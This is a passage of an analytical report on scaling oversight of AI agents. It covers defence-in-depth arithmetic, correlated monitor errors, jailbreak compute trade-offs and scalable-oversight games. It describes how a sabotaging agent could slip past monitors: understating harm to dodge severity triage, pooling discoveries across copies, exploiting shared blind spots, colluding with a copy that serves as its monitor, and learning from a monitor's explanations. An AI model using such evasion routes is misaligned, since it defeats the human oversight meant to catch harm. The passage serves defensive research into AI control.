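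The load can also fall. In one week of November, curl received eight reports and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's email of November 21. But other projects have the same trouble. A Linux Foundation survey, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, found that maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, since most of the people and companies who send these reports are trying to help.

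### Do fixes keep pace?

The largest public record comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners have used AI to look for flaws in important software since April 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger since September, but only 15 fixes.

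That makes the share fixed about 0.6%, but this figure is misleading because most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October, of which its staff had been able to check about 6,000 by hand. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings in September, only 2,736 of which had entered Anthropic's disclosure process. The fixes amounted to 0.8% of all findings, or 7.4% of those in the disclosure process. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

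At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a higher count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%. The earlier count was 217, and new repairs probably can't explain the whole increase in four weeks, so the two counts may use different definitions. Fixes are well behind discoveries on either count, but these figures can't show how much of the delay comes from maintainers and how much from Anthropic's own checking.

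The 18,000 issues in the article's title were in Anthropic's own systems, which its employees repair. Repair capacity is much easier to raise among employees than among volunteers. But the article doesn't give the number of internal issues found, so the comparison can't show that Anthropic's repairs kept pace with discovery either.

### What the replies cost

**Triage** directs attention to the cases that matter most. Since October 26, curl has kept only reports of high or critical severity private and handled the rest in public, where anyone can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that each report takes no less work and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. Volunteers submitted fixes, but he had to spend more time reviewing their code.

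Sorting by severity works for curl partly because reporters hardly ever understate a problem. An AI agent that wanted to hide sabotage would understate it, so if a company reads only the alarming cases, the agent can avoid review by making its sabotage look minor. Sampling at random avoids this, but it misses rare events. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of network monitors that log one packet in every thousand. An adversary who needs only one packet has a 99.9% chance of not being logged.

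**Rate limits** reduce the load directly. curl now limits each contributor to two open code submissions, and in July 2026 it accepted no vulnerability reports. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers recovered, and paying customers still got support. But anyone who found a serious flaw in July had to wait until August to report it, while attackers could keep looking. When he wrote, Stenberg did not yet know whether any attackers had benefited.

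A company with too many alerts can limit its agents in the same way. Halving the actions in the earlier example would cut the number of reviewers needed from 21 to 11, but it would also halve the agents' output.

**Charging senders** would make them bear some of the cost of review. A deposit of $36 per finding would cover half an hour of review at Contrast Security's rate. It would also raise the upfront cost of the $315 scan to about $128,000 for anyone who submitted everything it found. Few people would send unchecked results at that price, but an honest student might not report a real flaw either, and a well-funded attacker could still pay. A company could similarly charge each team for the alerts its agents raise, which would give teams a reason to fix noisy agents but also to argue for weaker monitoring.

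Reviewers can ask senders for work instead of money. A working demonstration of the flaw used to be a good test of effort, but Stenberg notes that a reporter can now get one from an AI with a prompt or two. Checking AI findings before sending them still takes a lot of work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This spares the maintainers that work, but someone at GitHub or Microsoft has to do it, and any real flaw they wrongly discard never reaches the people who could fix it.

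**AI reviewers** can read the alerts before people do. Suppose a second monitor in the million-action example dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones. About 108 alerts a day remain, so the company needs three human reviewers instead of 21, but it catches 81% of adversarial actions instead of 90%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed actions can do, and on whether the other 18 people can catch more some other way.

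The bottleneck may also move to a later stage, such as repairing software flaws and releasing a new version. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) argues that AI helps defenders only when they can absorb the findings and ship the fixes. In his weekly email on December 5, Stenberg mentioned another 25 findings from OSS Scanner, all low severity. The team had put off handling them all until after the next release, which already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce.

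## Layered defences, repeated attempts and shared failures

Monitors that catch an agent nine times in ten will eventually miss it if it can keep trying. The usual remedy is *defence in depth*, which means using several different checks so that an action does harm only if it passes all of them. A company might have a monitor read an agent's code, run automatic tests on it, and have a second monitor read it again before release. If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so they can provide strong protection with remarkably little oversight capacity. But AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, so layers that rely on them may not fail independently.

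### How layers multiply

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how many layers a defender needs against large numbers of AI-driven cyberattacks. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, one attempt gets past them all with probability *p*^*n*. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

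When this chance is small, it is roughly *N* times *p*^*n*, so an extra layer makes up for 1/*p* times as many attempts. The table shows the chance of at least one success when each layer fails one time in ten.

| Layers | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 1.0% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 63% |
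| 7 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The risk falls from near certainty to almost nothing over about four layers, so this model has a capacity threshold, near *n* = ln *N*/ln(1/*p*). The threshold grows only with the logarithm of *N*, so the required ratio of layers to attempts is not fixed. A defender facing a thousand times as many attempts needs three more layers.

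Many weak layers can together provide strong protection. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time limit the risk of a breach across five attempts to 0.1%. Twenty-five such layers would keep the risk that low across a million attempts. Lohn gives every layer the same failure rate, which is the worst case for a given average. For example, if one layer never fails and another always fails, their average failure rate is 50%, but nothing gets past both.

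*N* counts only attempts that differ from one another. Lohn points out that the copies in today's mass attacks, such as worms, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target because they all try the same thing. A thousand agents repeating one trick are therefore close to a single attempt, but Lohn worries that AI agents could be inventive enough to each try something different.

The formula also leaves out the false alarms that each layer adds. In the earlier example of a million actions a day, a monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate kept 21 reviewers busy. Six such monitors, each raising its false alarms on different actions, would flag nearly 6,000 actions a day and occupy 120 reviewers.

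### Attackers who learn

A burglar who has picked the lock on the front door doesn't have to pick it again to try the safe. In Lohn's second model, an attacker who breaks a layer can keep passing it until the defender notices the intrusion. Breaking a layer takes (1 − *p*)/*p* failed attempts on average. If the defender detects each attempt with probability *d*, Lohn puts the chance that one attacker breaks every layer unnoticed at

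(1 − *d*)^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

With *N*ₐ separate attackers, and with *d* and *p* both small, Lohn's condition for a viable defence is

*nd*/*p* − ln(*N*ₐ) > 1

preferably with a few units to spare. Lohn's example has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, a 5% chance of detection per attempt, and 100,000 attackers. The left-hand side is 15 − 11.5 = 3.5. An attacker needs 285 failed attempts on average, and 0.95^285 is about one in 2.2 million, so the chance that any of the 100,000 gets through is about 4.4%. That agrees with Lohn's figure of less than 5%.

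The true risk in this example is far higher, because the formula gives every attacker average luck. Among 100,000 attackers, some will break layer after layer within a few tries and give the defender few chances to notice. An attacker with average luck gets past one layer unnoticed 38% of the time. Averaged over lucky and unlucky runs, the chance is

*p*/(*p* + *d* − *pd*)

or 51%. Over 15 layers, that difference compounds to a factor of about a hundred. Four or five of the 100,000 attackers get through on average, and a breach is about 99% likely. The defender would need 22 layers to bring the risk below 5%.

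Lohn's main conclusion still holds after this correction. Each layer still stops a constant share of the remaining attackers, about half in this case, so one more layer offsets roughly a doubling of attackers. But better detection or harder layers help less than extra layers do, although Lohn argues that they help just as much. By his formula, doubling the number of layers, the detection rate or the attempts needed per layer cuts the risk to about one in a hundred million. With luck included, doubling the layers cuts it to 0.02%, while doubling either of the others leaves it near 1%. Lohn (2026), a version prepared for WEIS, a workshop on the economics of information security, uses the same equations and example.

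Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because a defender might be listening. Copies of one AI agent may have less reason to be cautious. If they pooled their discoveries and the defender repaired nothing, they would break all 15 layers after about 300 attempts, with about 14 agents detected along the way. Lohn also assumes that the defender repairs every broken layer on detecting an attacker, so the next agent would have to start over. Against agents that share discoveries, that repair helps more than several extra layers would, provided it fixes the weakness and doesn't just reset a password.

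### One flaw in common

If six layers of defence each miss one attempt in ten, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts gets past all six is about 0.1%. The risk rises to about 1.1% if there is also a 1% chance that all six share a lasting flaw and the adversary finds it. Such a flaw might be an inability to recognise one kind of sabotage. Adding fifty more layers with the same flaw would reduce the risk only to about 1%.

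A flaw is much worse when each new attempt has a fresh chance of exploiting it. If, say, 1% of code changes are too convoluted for any of the monitors to follow, each attempt has its own 1% chance of getting past them all. The adversary then has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and is almost certain to succeed within 1,000.

The risk over 1,000 attempts stays at or below 0.1% only if all the layers fail together no more than about once in a million attempts. Such a low rate is very hard to verify. A company that runs 3,000 varied test attacks and stops every one can be 95% confident only that the joint failure rate is below one in a thousand. It would need about three million tests to show a rate below one in a million.

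Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten layers. If each fails 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently and 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai then compared seven methods of making AI systems safe, most of them training methods, against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three methods they considered easiest to adopt, all of which train a model on feedback from people or other AI systems, were vulnerable to the same five conditions. The methods vulnerable to the fewest conditions were expensive or likely to produce less capable systems. These were exploratory judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a company that chooses its layers by price may end up with several that fail under the same conditions.

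### How alike the mistakes of AI systems are

For two monitors, the cost of shared errors has an exact formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of AI systems that check claims. If the two accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

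where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Two monitors that each miss 10% of violations would both miss 1% if they were independent, but 4.2% if *ρ* were 0.36.

That is the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues found between models of the same family, such as two Llama models from Meta, when they read each model's verdict from its internal activity. For models of different families, the average was 0.26, which would cut the joint misses in this example to 3.3%. Lowering each monitor's miss rate from 10% to 8% would have the same effect. In their data, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and this advantage disappeared when they read the verdicts with another method. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Buying monitors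 from two companies is therefore a weak safeguard unless both monitors are accurate.

Part of the reason is that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. They also simulated employers who use 20 different models to screen job applicants, each keeping the top quarter. About 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20, compared with 0.3% if the models had chosen independently, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

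The problem seems to grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score called CAPA. It allows for the fact that two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, their similarity score, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.42. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. Across 130 models, the score rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

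Results for larger groups are worse than those for pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. When *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry as much information as

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one if they had erred independently. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

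*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. If an adversary had a 5.2% chance of finding such a gap at each attempt, it would have even odds of finding one within 13 attempts. The 5.2% figure is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

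Chen also proves that data on pairs of monitors cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three monitors each miss half of all sabotage, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as they would if they were independent. All three together might miss an eighth. But they could also miss a quarter, if every act of sabotage gets past either exactly one monitor or all three, or nothing, if every act gets past either exactly two monitors or none. A company that wants to know how often all its layers fail at once has to test them together.

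How a company combines its monitors' verdicts also affects how many attacks it catches. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Letting any one monitor raise an alarm would catch more attacks than requiring a majority, but it would also produce more false alarms.

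The models in these experiments answered questions or checked claims, so the figures may not apply to monitors that look for sabotage. Those monitors could do worse, because an adversary can search for cases that all of them miss, while a set of test questions includes such cases only by chance.

Companies can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, they must share an error. This method caught 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' own answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. It cannot catch cases where both models confidently get the comparison backwards.

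### When the monitor is a copy of the agent

A company's best model is often the obvious monitor for agents that run on that same model. It is already available and at least as capable as the agents, and METR found that a monitor's accuracy depends on how capable it is relative to the agent.

But a copy also has the agent's misconceptions. If the agent leaves a security hole in a program because it misunderstands how a library works, a copy will probably find nothing wrong with the program. Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this in models used as judges, which mark a wrong answer as correct if they would have given the same answer.

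A copy might also favour the agent. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation reflected better answers, because models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves. Controlling for accuracy left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. These results do not suggest that the judges favoured similar models deliberately, but Dung and Mai list deliberate collusion between AI systems as one way that supervision of one system by another could fail.

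A weaker model can therefore make a better second monitor than another copy of the agent. Suppose the first monitor is a copy that misses 10% of violations. If a second copy's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first's, 9.1% of violations would still get past both. A different model that misses 30% would be a poor choice as the only monitor, but if its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the first monitor's, adding it would reduce the violations that get past both to 5.7%.

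*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that developers treat independent and shared failures separately. For independent failures, they can measure how often each system misbehaves and calculate how often such failures would coincide. For shared failures, they have to list possible causes and argue that each is unlikely, which leaves out any cause nobody has thought of. It therefore helps if some layers don't depend on an AI system's judgement. For example, an agent without the password to a database cannot delete it, even if every monitor would have approved the deletion.

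### When both sides grow

Cheaper AI lets attackers make more attempts and defenders run more checks. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that equal growth in both sides' investments favours the attacker while those investments are small and the defender once they are large. Their article for a wider audience, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), illustrates this with two armies at a border. If both armies are too small to cover it, doubling them mostly lets the attacker send more soldiers through the gaps. The gaps close once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

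They expect the same pattern in the search for software flaws. In a simple example, a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender are equally likely to find any given one, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use about nine. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50%, then falls to about nine at 90% and one at 99%.

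An attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed. When each side finds 99% of the flaws, there is a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one such flaw. The defender has to find 99.99% to reduce that chance to 1%. Garfinkel and Dafoe are probably right about the direction of the curve, but defenders may be a long way from its safe end. In their argument, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender finds it, but the backlogs at curl and Project Glasswing show how long a repair can take.

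Shared blind spots greatly weaken a set of monitors, but here they help the defender. If both sides search with the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving the attacker fewer to use. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker has a better model or searches the program first.

A company that oversees its own agents can reach the part of the curve that favours the defender sooner than an army can, because it can pay for monitors to read everything the agents do. The monitors may still fail to recognise some sabotage.

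*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviewed nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that there is no single answer to how AI affects the balance. One argument on the attackers' side is that they need only one success, and one on the defenders' side is that attackers must get past every defence. Both are true, and the formula for layers includes both, the first as *N* and the second as *n*.

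### Defences that attackers can wear down

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's border example, a soldier who fills a gap goes on filling it. An AI monitor may not, because attackers can study it and learn to evade it. Bono calls the resulting loss the adversarial discount. Without attacker AI, the chance of a breach in Bono's model was 1/(2 + *d*). With it, the chance becomes

*h*/(*h* + 1 + *δd*)

where *h* is how many times stronger AI makes the attack, and *δ* is the share of its original effectiveness that each unit of defence keeps. The table uses invented values, in which AI doubles the strength of the attack and halves the effectiveness of each unit of defence.

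| Units of defence | No attacker AI | Stronger attack only | Stronger attack and weakened defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 8 | 10% | 18% | 29% |

The more defences a system has, the more an attacker gains by learning to weaken them. This defender would need 34 units instead of eight to get back from 29% to 10%.

Bono compares the effect of one more unit of attack with that of one more unit of defence in an *arms race ratio*:

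*R* = *h*′(1 + *δd*)/(*hδ*) + |*δ*′|*d*/*δ*

Here *h*′ and *δ*′ are the rates at which *h* rises and *δ* falls as the attacker invests. Suppose they start at 0.5 and −0.2. Before the attacker has invested anything, *R* is then 0.5 + 0.7*d*. The first unit of defence does twice as much as the first unit of attack, but once *d* passes about 0.7, a unit of defence does less than a unit of attack. This is not a capacity threshold, because more defence still lowers the chance of a breach. Bono also proves that if AI does not erode defences too quickly, the contest has at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, though it can be an expensive one.

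Defenders usually have several places to protect, such as email, stored code and cloud accounts. If a defender spreads eight units of defence evenly over eight places, the attacker has a 33% chance of breaching each one and a 96% chance of breaching at least one. If evidence from each place improves detection everywhere, so that each has the benefit of all eight units, the chance at each place falls to 10%. Bono shows that full sharing of this kind can remove the number of places from the arms race ratio, but an attacker who can try all eight still has a 57% chance of breaching at least one. A company that pools all its evidence in one system is also exposed to that system's blind spots.

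In an extension of the model, Bono does find a threshold. Once the defender's ability to link evidence from different places passes a critical level, complex attacks that touch several of those places are no longer profitable, and attackers return to simpler ones. This result nearly follows from Bono's assumptions that such attacks are profitable when the defender can link nothing and unprofitable when it can link enough. Still, it is a reason to expect that connecting a company's existing monitors could matter more than adding new ones. Bono has no data on how fast attackers erode a defence, though other researchers have measured how much robustness increases with extra computing power.

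## Measured exchange rates between attacking and defending compute

Most experiments on attack and defence compute use *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get an AI model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, or similar inputs that make a classifier give the wrong answer. These experiments measure how much compute it takes to make a model harder to fool. They are relevant to oversight because a monitor is also a model that an adversary can try to fool, but they don't measure how many monitors a fleet of agents needs.

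### Training against attacks

The most direct comparison comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested models that classify text, for instance as spam or ordinary email. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They defended these models with *adversarial training*, in which the defender repeatedly attacks its own model and retrains it with the attacked examples added to the training data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks.

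They then measured how much compute an attacker needed per input to keep a 2% success rate as the defender used more compute for training. On logarithmic scales, the slope of attacker compute against defender compute was below 1 for every model size. When the defender doubles its compute, the attacker can get back to 2% by less than doubling its own.

A slope below 1 means that no fixed ratio of defence to attack compute is enough, because the ratio needed to hold the attacker to 2% rises as both sides use more compute. With a slope of *s*, the defence compute needed grows as the attack compute to the power 1/*s*. If the slope were 0.5, making an attack require ten times as much compute would take a hundred times as much training compute, and making it require a hundred times as much would take ten thousand times as much.

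Adam Gleave, a co-author who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, said in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024) that defence already needed orders of magnitude more compute than attack. He described the two amounts as growing in proportion, a slope of 1, so the published slopes are less favourable to the defender than his account.

The defender trains once, while the attacker uses compute on every input, so comparing training compute with the compute for a single attack makes the defender look worse off than it is. If training takes 10,000 times as much compute as attacking one input, the attackers will have used more compute than the defender after more than 10,000 attacks. By then, though, about 200 of the attacks would have succeeded.

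Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, one increase in model size of more than fiftyfold made the attack succeed more often. That general finding still holds, as *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the compute an attacker needs, found that the benefit of model size differed between types of attack. With adversarial training, however, the balance moved towards the defender as models grew. Howe and colleagues think that, if this trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute than defending them.

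*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the same data to quantify the trend. It held the strength of the attack fixed and calculated how much defensive training compute each model needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10%. On the spam task, this compute grew as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. As a share of the compute used for the model's original training, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

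The same attack takes about ten times as much compute against a model ten times as large, because every step runs the model. So for each tenfold increase in model size, the attacker's compute rose about two and a half times as much as the defender's.

This estimate is probably too optimistic for defenders. The smaller models went through more rounds of training against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which plausibly inflated their compute use and made the growth look flatter. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same training schedule, the exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. Canale also proves that if total compute is the sum of parts that grow at different rates, measurements on small models will understate the growth for large ones, because the fastest-growing part matters only at large sizes.

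Choosing the right attacks to train against mattered more than model size. When the defender trained the same classifiers against a weaker attack, no model size or amount of training in the experiment cut the stronger attack's success rate to the 10% target. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Howe and colleagues saw a similar limit when they changed the form of the attack after training. Large models kept most of their resistance after a small change, but no model did so reliably after a bigger one.

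Canale's second experiment is closer to the problem of a rogue agent. It used models of five sizes, each planted with a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger would set off. Removing the behaviour took 128 to 256 training examples when the defender knew the trigger, and failed at four of the five sizes when the defender didn't.

### Longer reasoning

A defender can also let an existing model reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) varied how long two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering, without training them against the attacks. It also varied the attacker's effort. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic questions containing misleading text, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased, for any fixed amount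 of attacker effort.

Human attackers gave a less dramatic result. Forty testers tried to break o1-preview at five reasoning settings without knowing which one they faced.

| Reasoning setting | Attacks from other settings that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest reasoning setting roughly doubled the work of finding a new attack. Raising reasoning beyond setting 3 hardly helped against attacks already found at another setting. Zaremba and colleagues don't say how much compute each setting used in this test, so the table shows that more reasoning makes new attacks harder to find but doesn't give an exchange rate.

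Extra reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous. Many questions have both harmful and innocent uses, and an attacker could often rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly broke any rule. Thinking for longer can help a model apply a rule more reliably, but it can't settle a case that the rule leaves open. Monitors have the same problem when they judge odd-looking edits to a program.

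In some tests, a little reasoning left the model more vulnerable to attack than none, apparently because it needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Attackers could also get a model to reason less, although a defender can flag unusually short reasoning.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning also made smaller open models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust if the reasoning was hidden from the attacker. When the attacker could read it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust, presumably because a longer text has more places where something harmful can appear. A company that shows its agents why a monitor blocked them should at least check that the explanation doesn't also help them avoid the monitor.

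How much a model gains from extra reasoning also depends on its earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added more robustness to models that were already robust, and that training on attacked data could increase this gain. Training and reasoning therefore work better together than as substitutes, and a company with an easily fooled monitor will probably gain little if it only makes the monitor reason for longer.

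### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Both sides can buy better models instead of running the same ones for longer. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had 22 AI models try to jailbreak 29 others. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with the same four methods and 50 requests, allowing up to 25 attempts per request. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

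If the attacker's score is *a* and the target's is *t*, both written as fractions, the capability gap is

*g* = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*t*/(1 − *t*))

The typical target then gave way with probability *p*, where

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 1.73*g* − 0.79

An attacker that scores 80% would succeed on 71% of requests against a target that scores 60%. The success rate would be 31% if both models scored 60%, and 8% if the attacker scored 60% and the target 80%. A defender with the better model has a considerable advantage, but loses it when attackers get an equally good model.

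Some targets did much better than the formula predicts. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted far stronger attackers, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. An attacker could break Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, and Grok in its weakest area for $24, but FAR.AI found no general jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. General capability seems unlikely to explain this difference.

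Those prices cover only the attack, so they can't give an exchange rate without the cost of each developer's safeguards. They do show that some developers have made attacks far more expensive than others have. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the results, describes Gleave as having been fairly pessimistic about defences until recently.

### Weaker overseers

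Jailbreak tests put the defender in the position of a target. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead had models play games in which one side was an overseer and the other an adversary. Each model received two ratings, one for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is *E*ᴳ and the adversary's is *E*ᴴ, the overseer wins with probability

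1/(1 + 10^((*E*ᴴ − *E*ᴳ)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player with a 400-point advantage wins ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between models' answers.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" used four games. In Mafia, a group had to find the hidden enemy among its members. In Debate, a judge had to decide which of two debaters was right. In Backdoor Code, an overseer looked for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, an overseer tried to stop a fictional AI system from escaping its company.

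General ability helped overseers more than adversaries in three of the games. In Backdoor Code it helped adversaries more, because more capable models produced working flaws more often. When a flaw did work, the overseer was no less likely to spot it if a more capable model had written it.

They also estimated how well oversight would work across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
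|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's result is weaker than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The other figures are low even with *nested oversight* using the best number of steps for each game. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still.

Nesting helps only when the game favours the overseer. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally able adversary, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. Against an adversary 600 points more able, a single overseer wins 24% of the time. If the gap is split into three steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and all three succeed 44% of the time. Without the initial advantage, a single overseer would win 3% of the time and the chain of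 three 1.4%, because every step in the chain must succeed.

These estimates extrapolate from fitted lines and assume the steps are independent. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest adversaries won hardly more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% figure seems to depend on extrapolation. The models were also instructed to play simple games, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The figures are better read as a warning about large gaps than as failure rates for any real monitor.

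*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for weak overseers. A group of them limited a stronger adversarial agent by adjusting their caution as violations were discovered. With the target violation rate set at 10%, the agent misbehaved 9.7% of the time in software tasks and 10.9% in text-based games. But the method's guarantee assumes that the overseers learn after each step whether something went wrong, and well-hidden sabotage may go undiscovered for months. The method also controls an average over time, so it is a poor safeguard against a single catastrophe.

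### How far behind outside attackers are

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and remove its safeguards, so the best such model gives a rough idea of what an outside attacker can run freely. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that these models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, put the general gap at about three months in December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

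A defender with access to the best closed models therefore has only a short lead. A monitor that nobody upgrades for a year will probably face attackers with a better model than its own. The lag is also not a strict limit, because some attackers get past a closed model's safeguards, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI.

A developer's own agents have no lag. They may run on a model that the developer has not yet released, in which case no stronger model exists to monitor them. The developer then has to choose between an equally capable monitor, which may share the agents' blind spots, and an older, weaker one that it trusts more.

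### A cheap check before an expensive one

Better design has reduced the cost of defence more than any of the trends in model size has. Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic estimated this overhead from the length of 1,000 real exchanges (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

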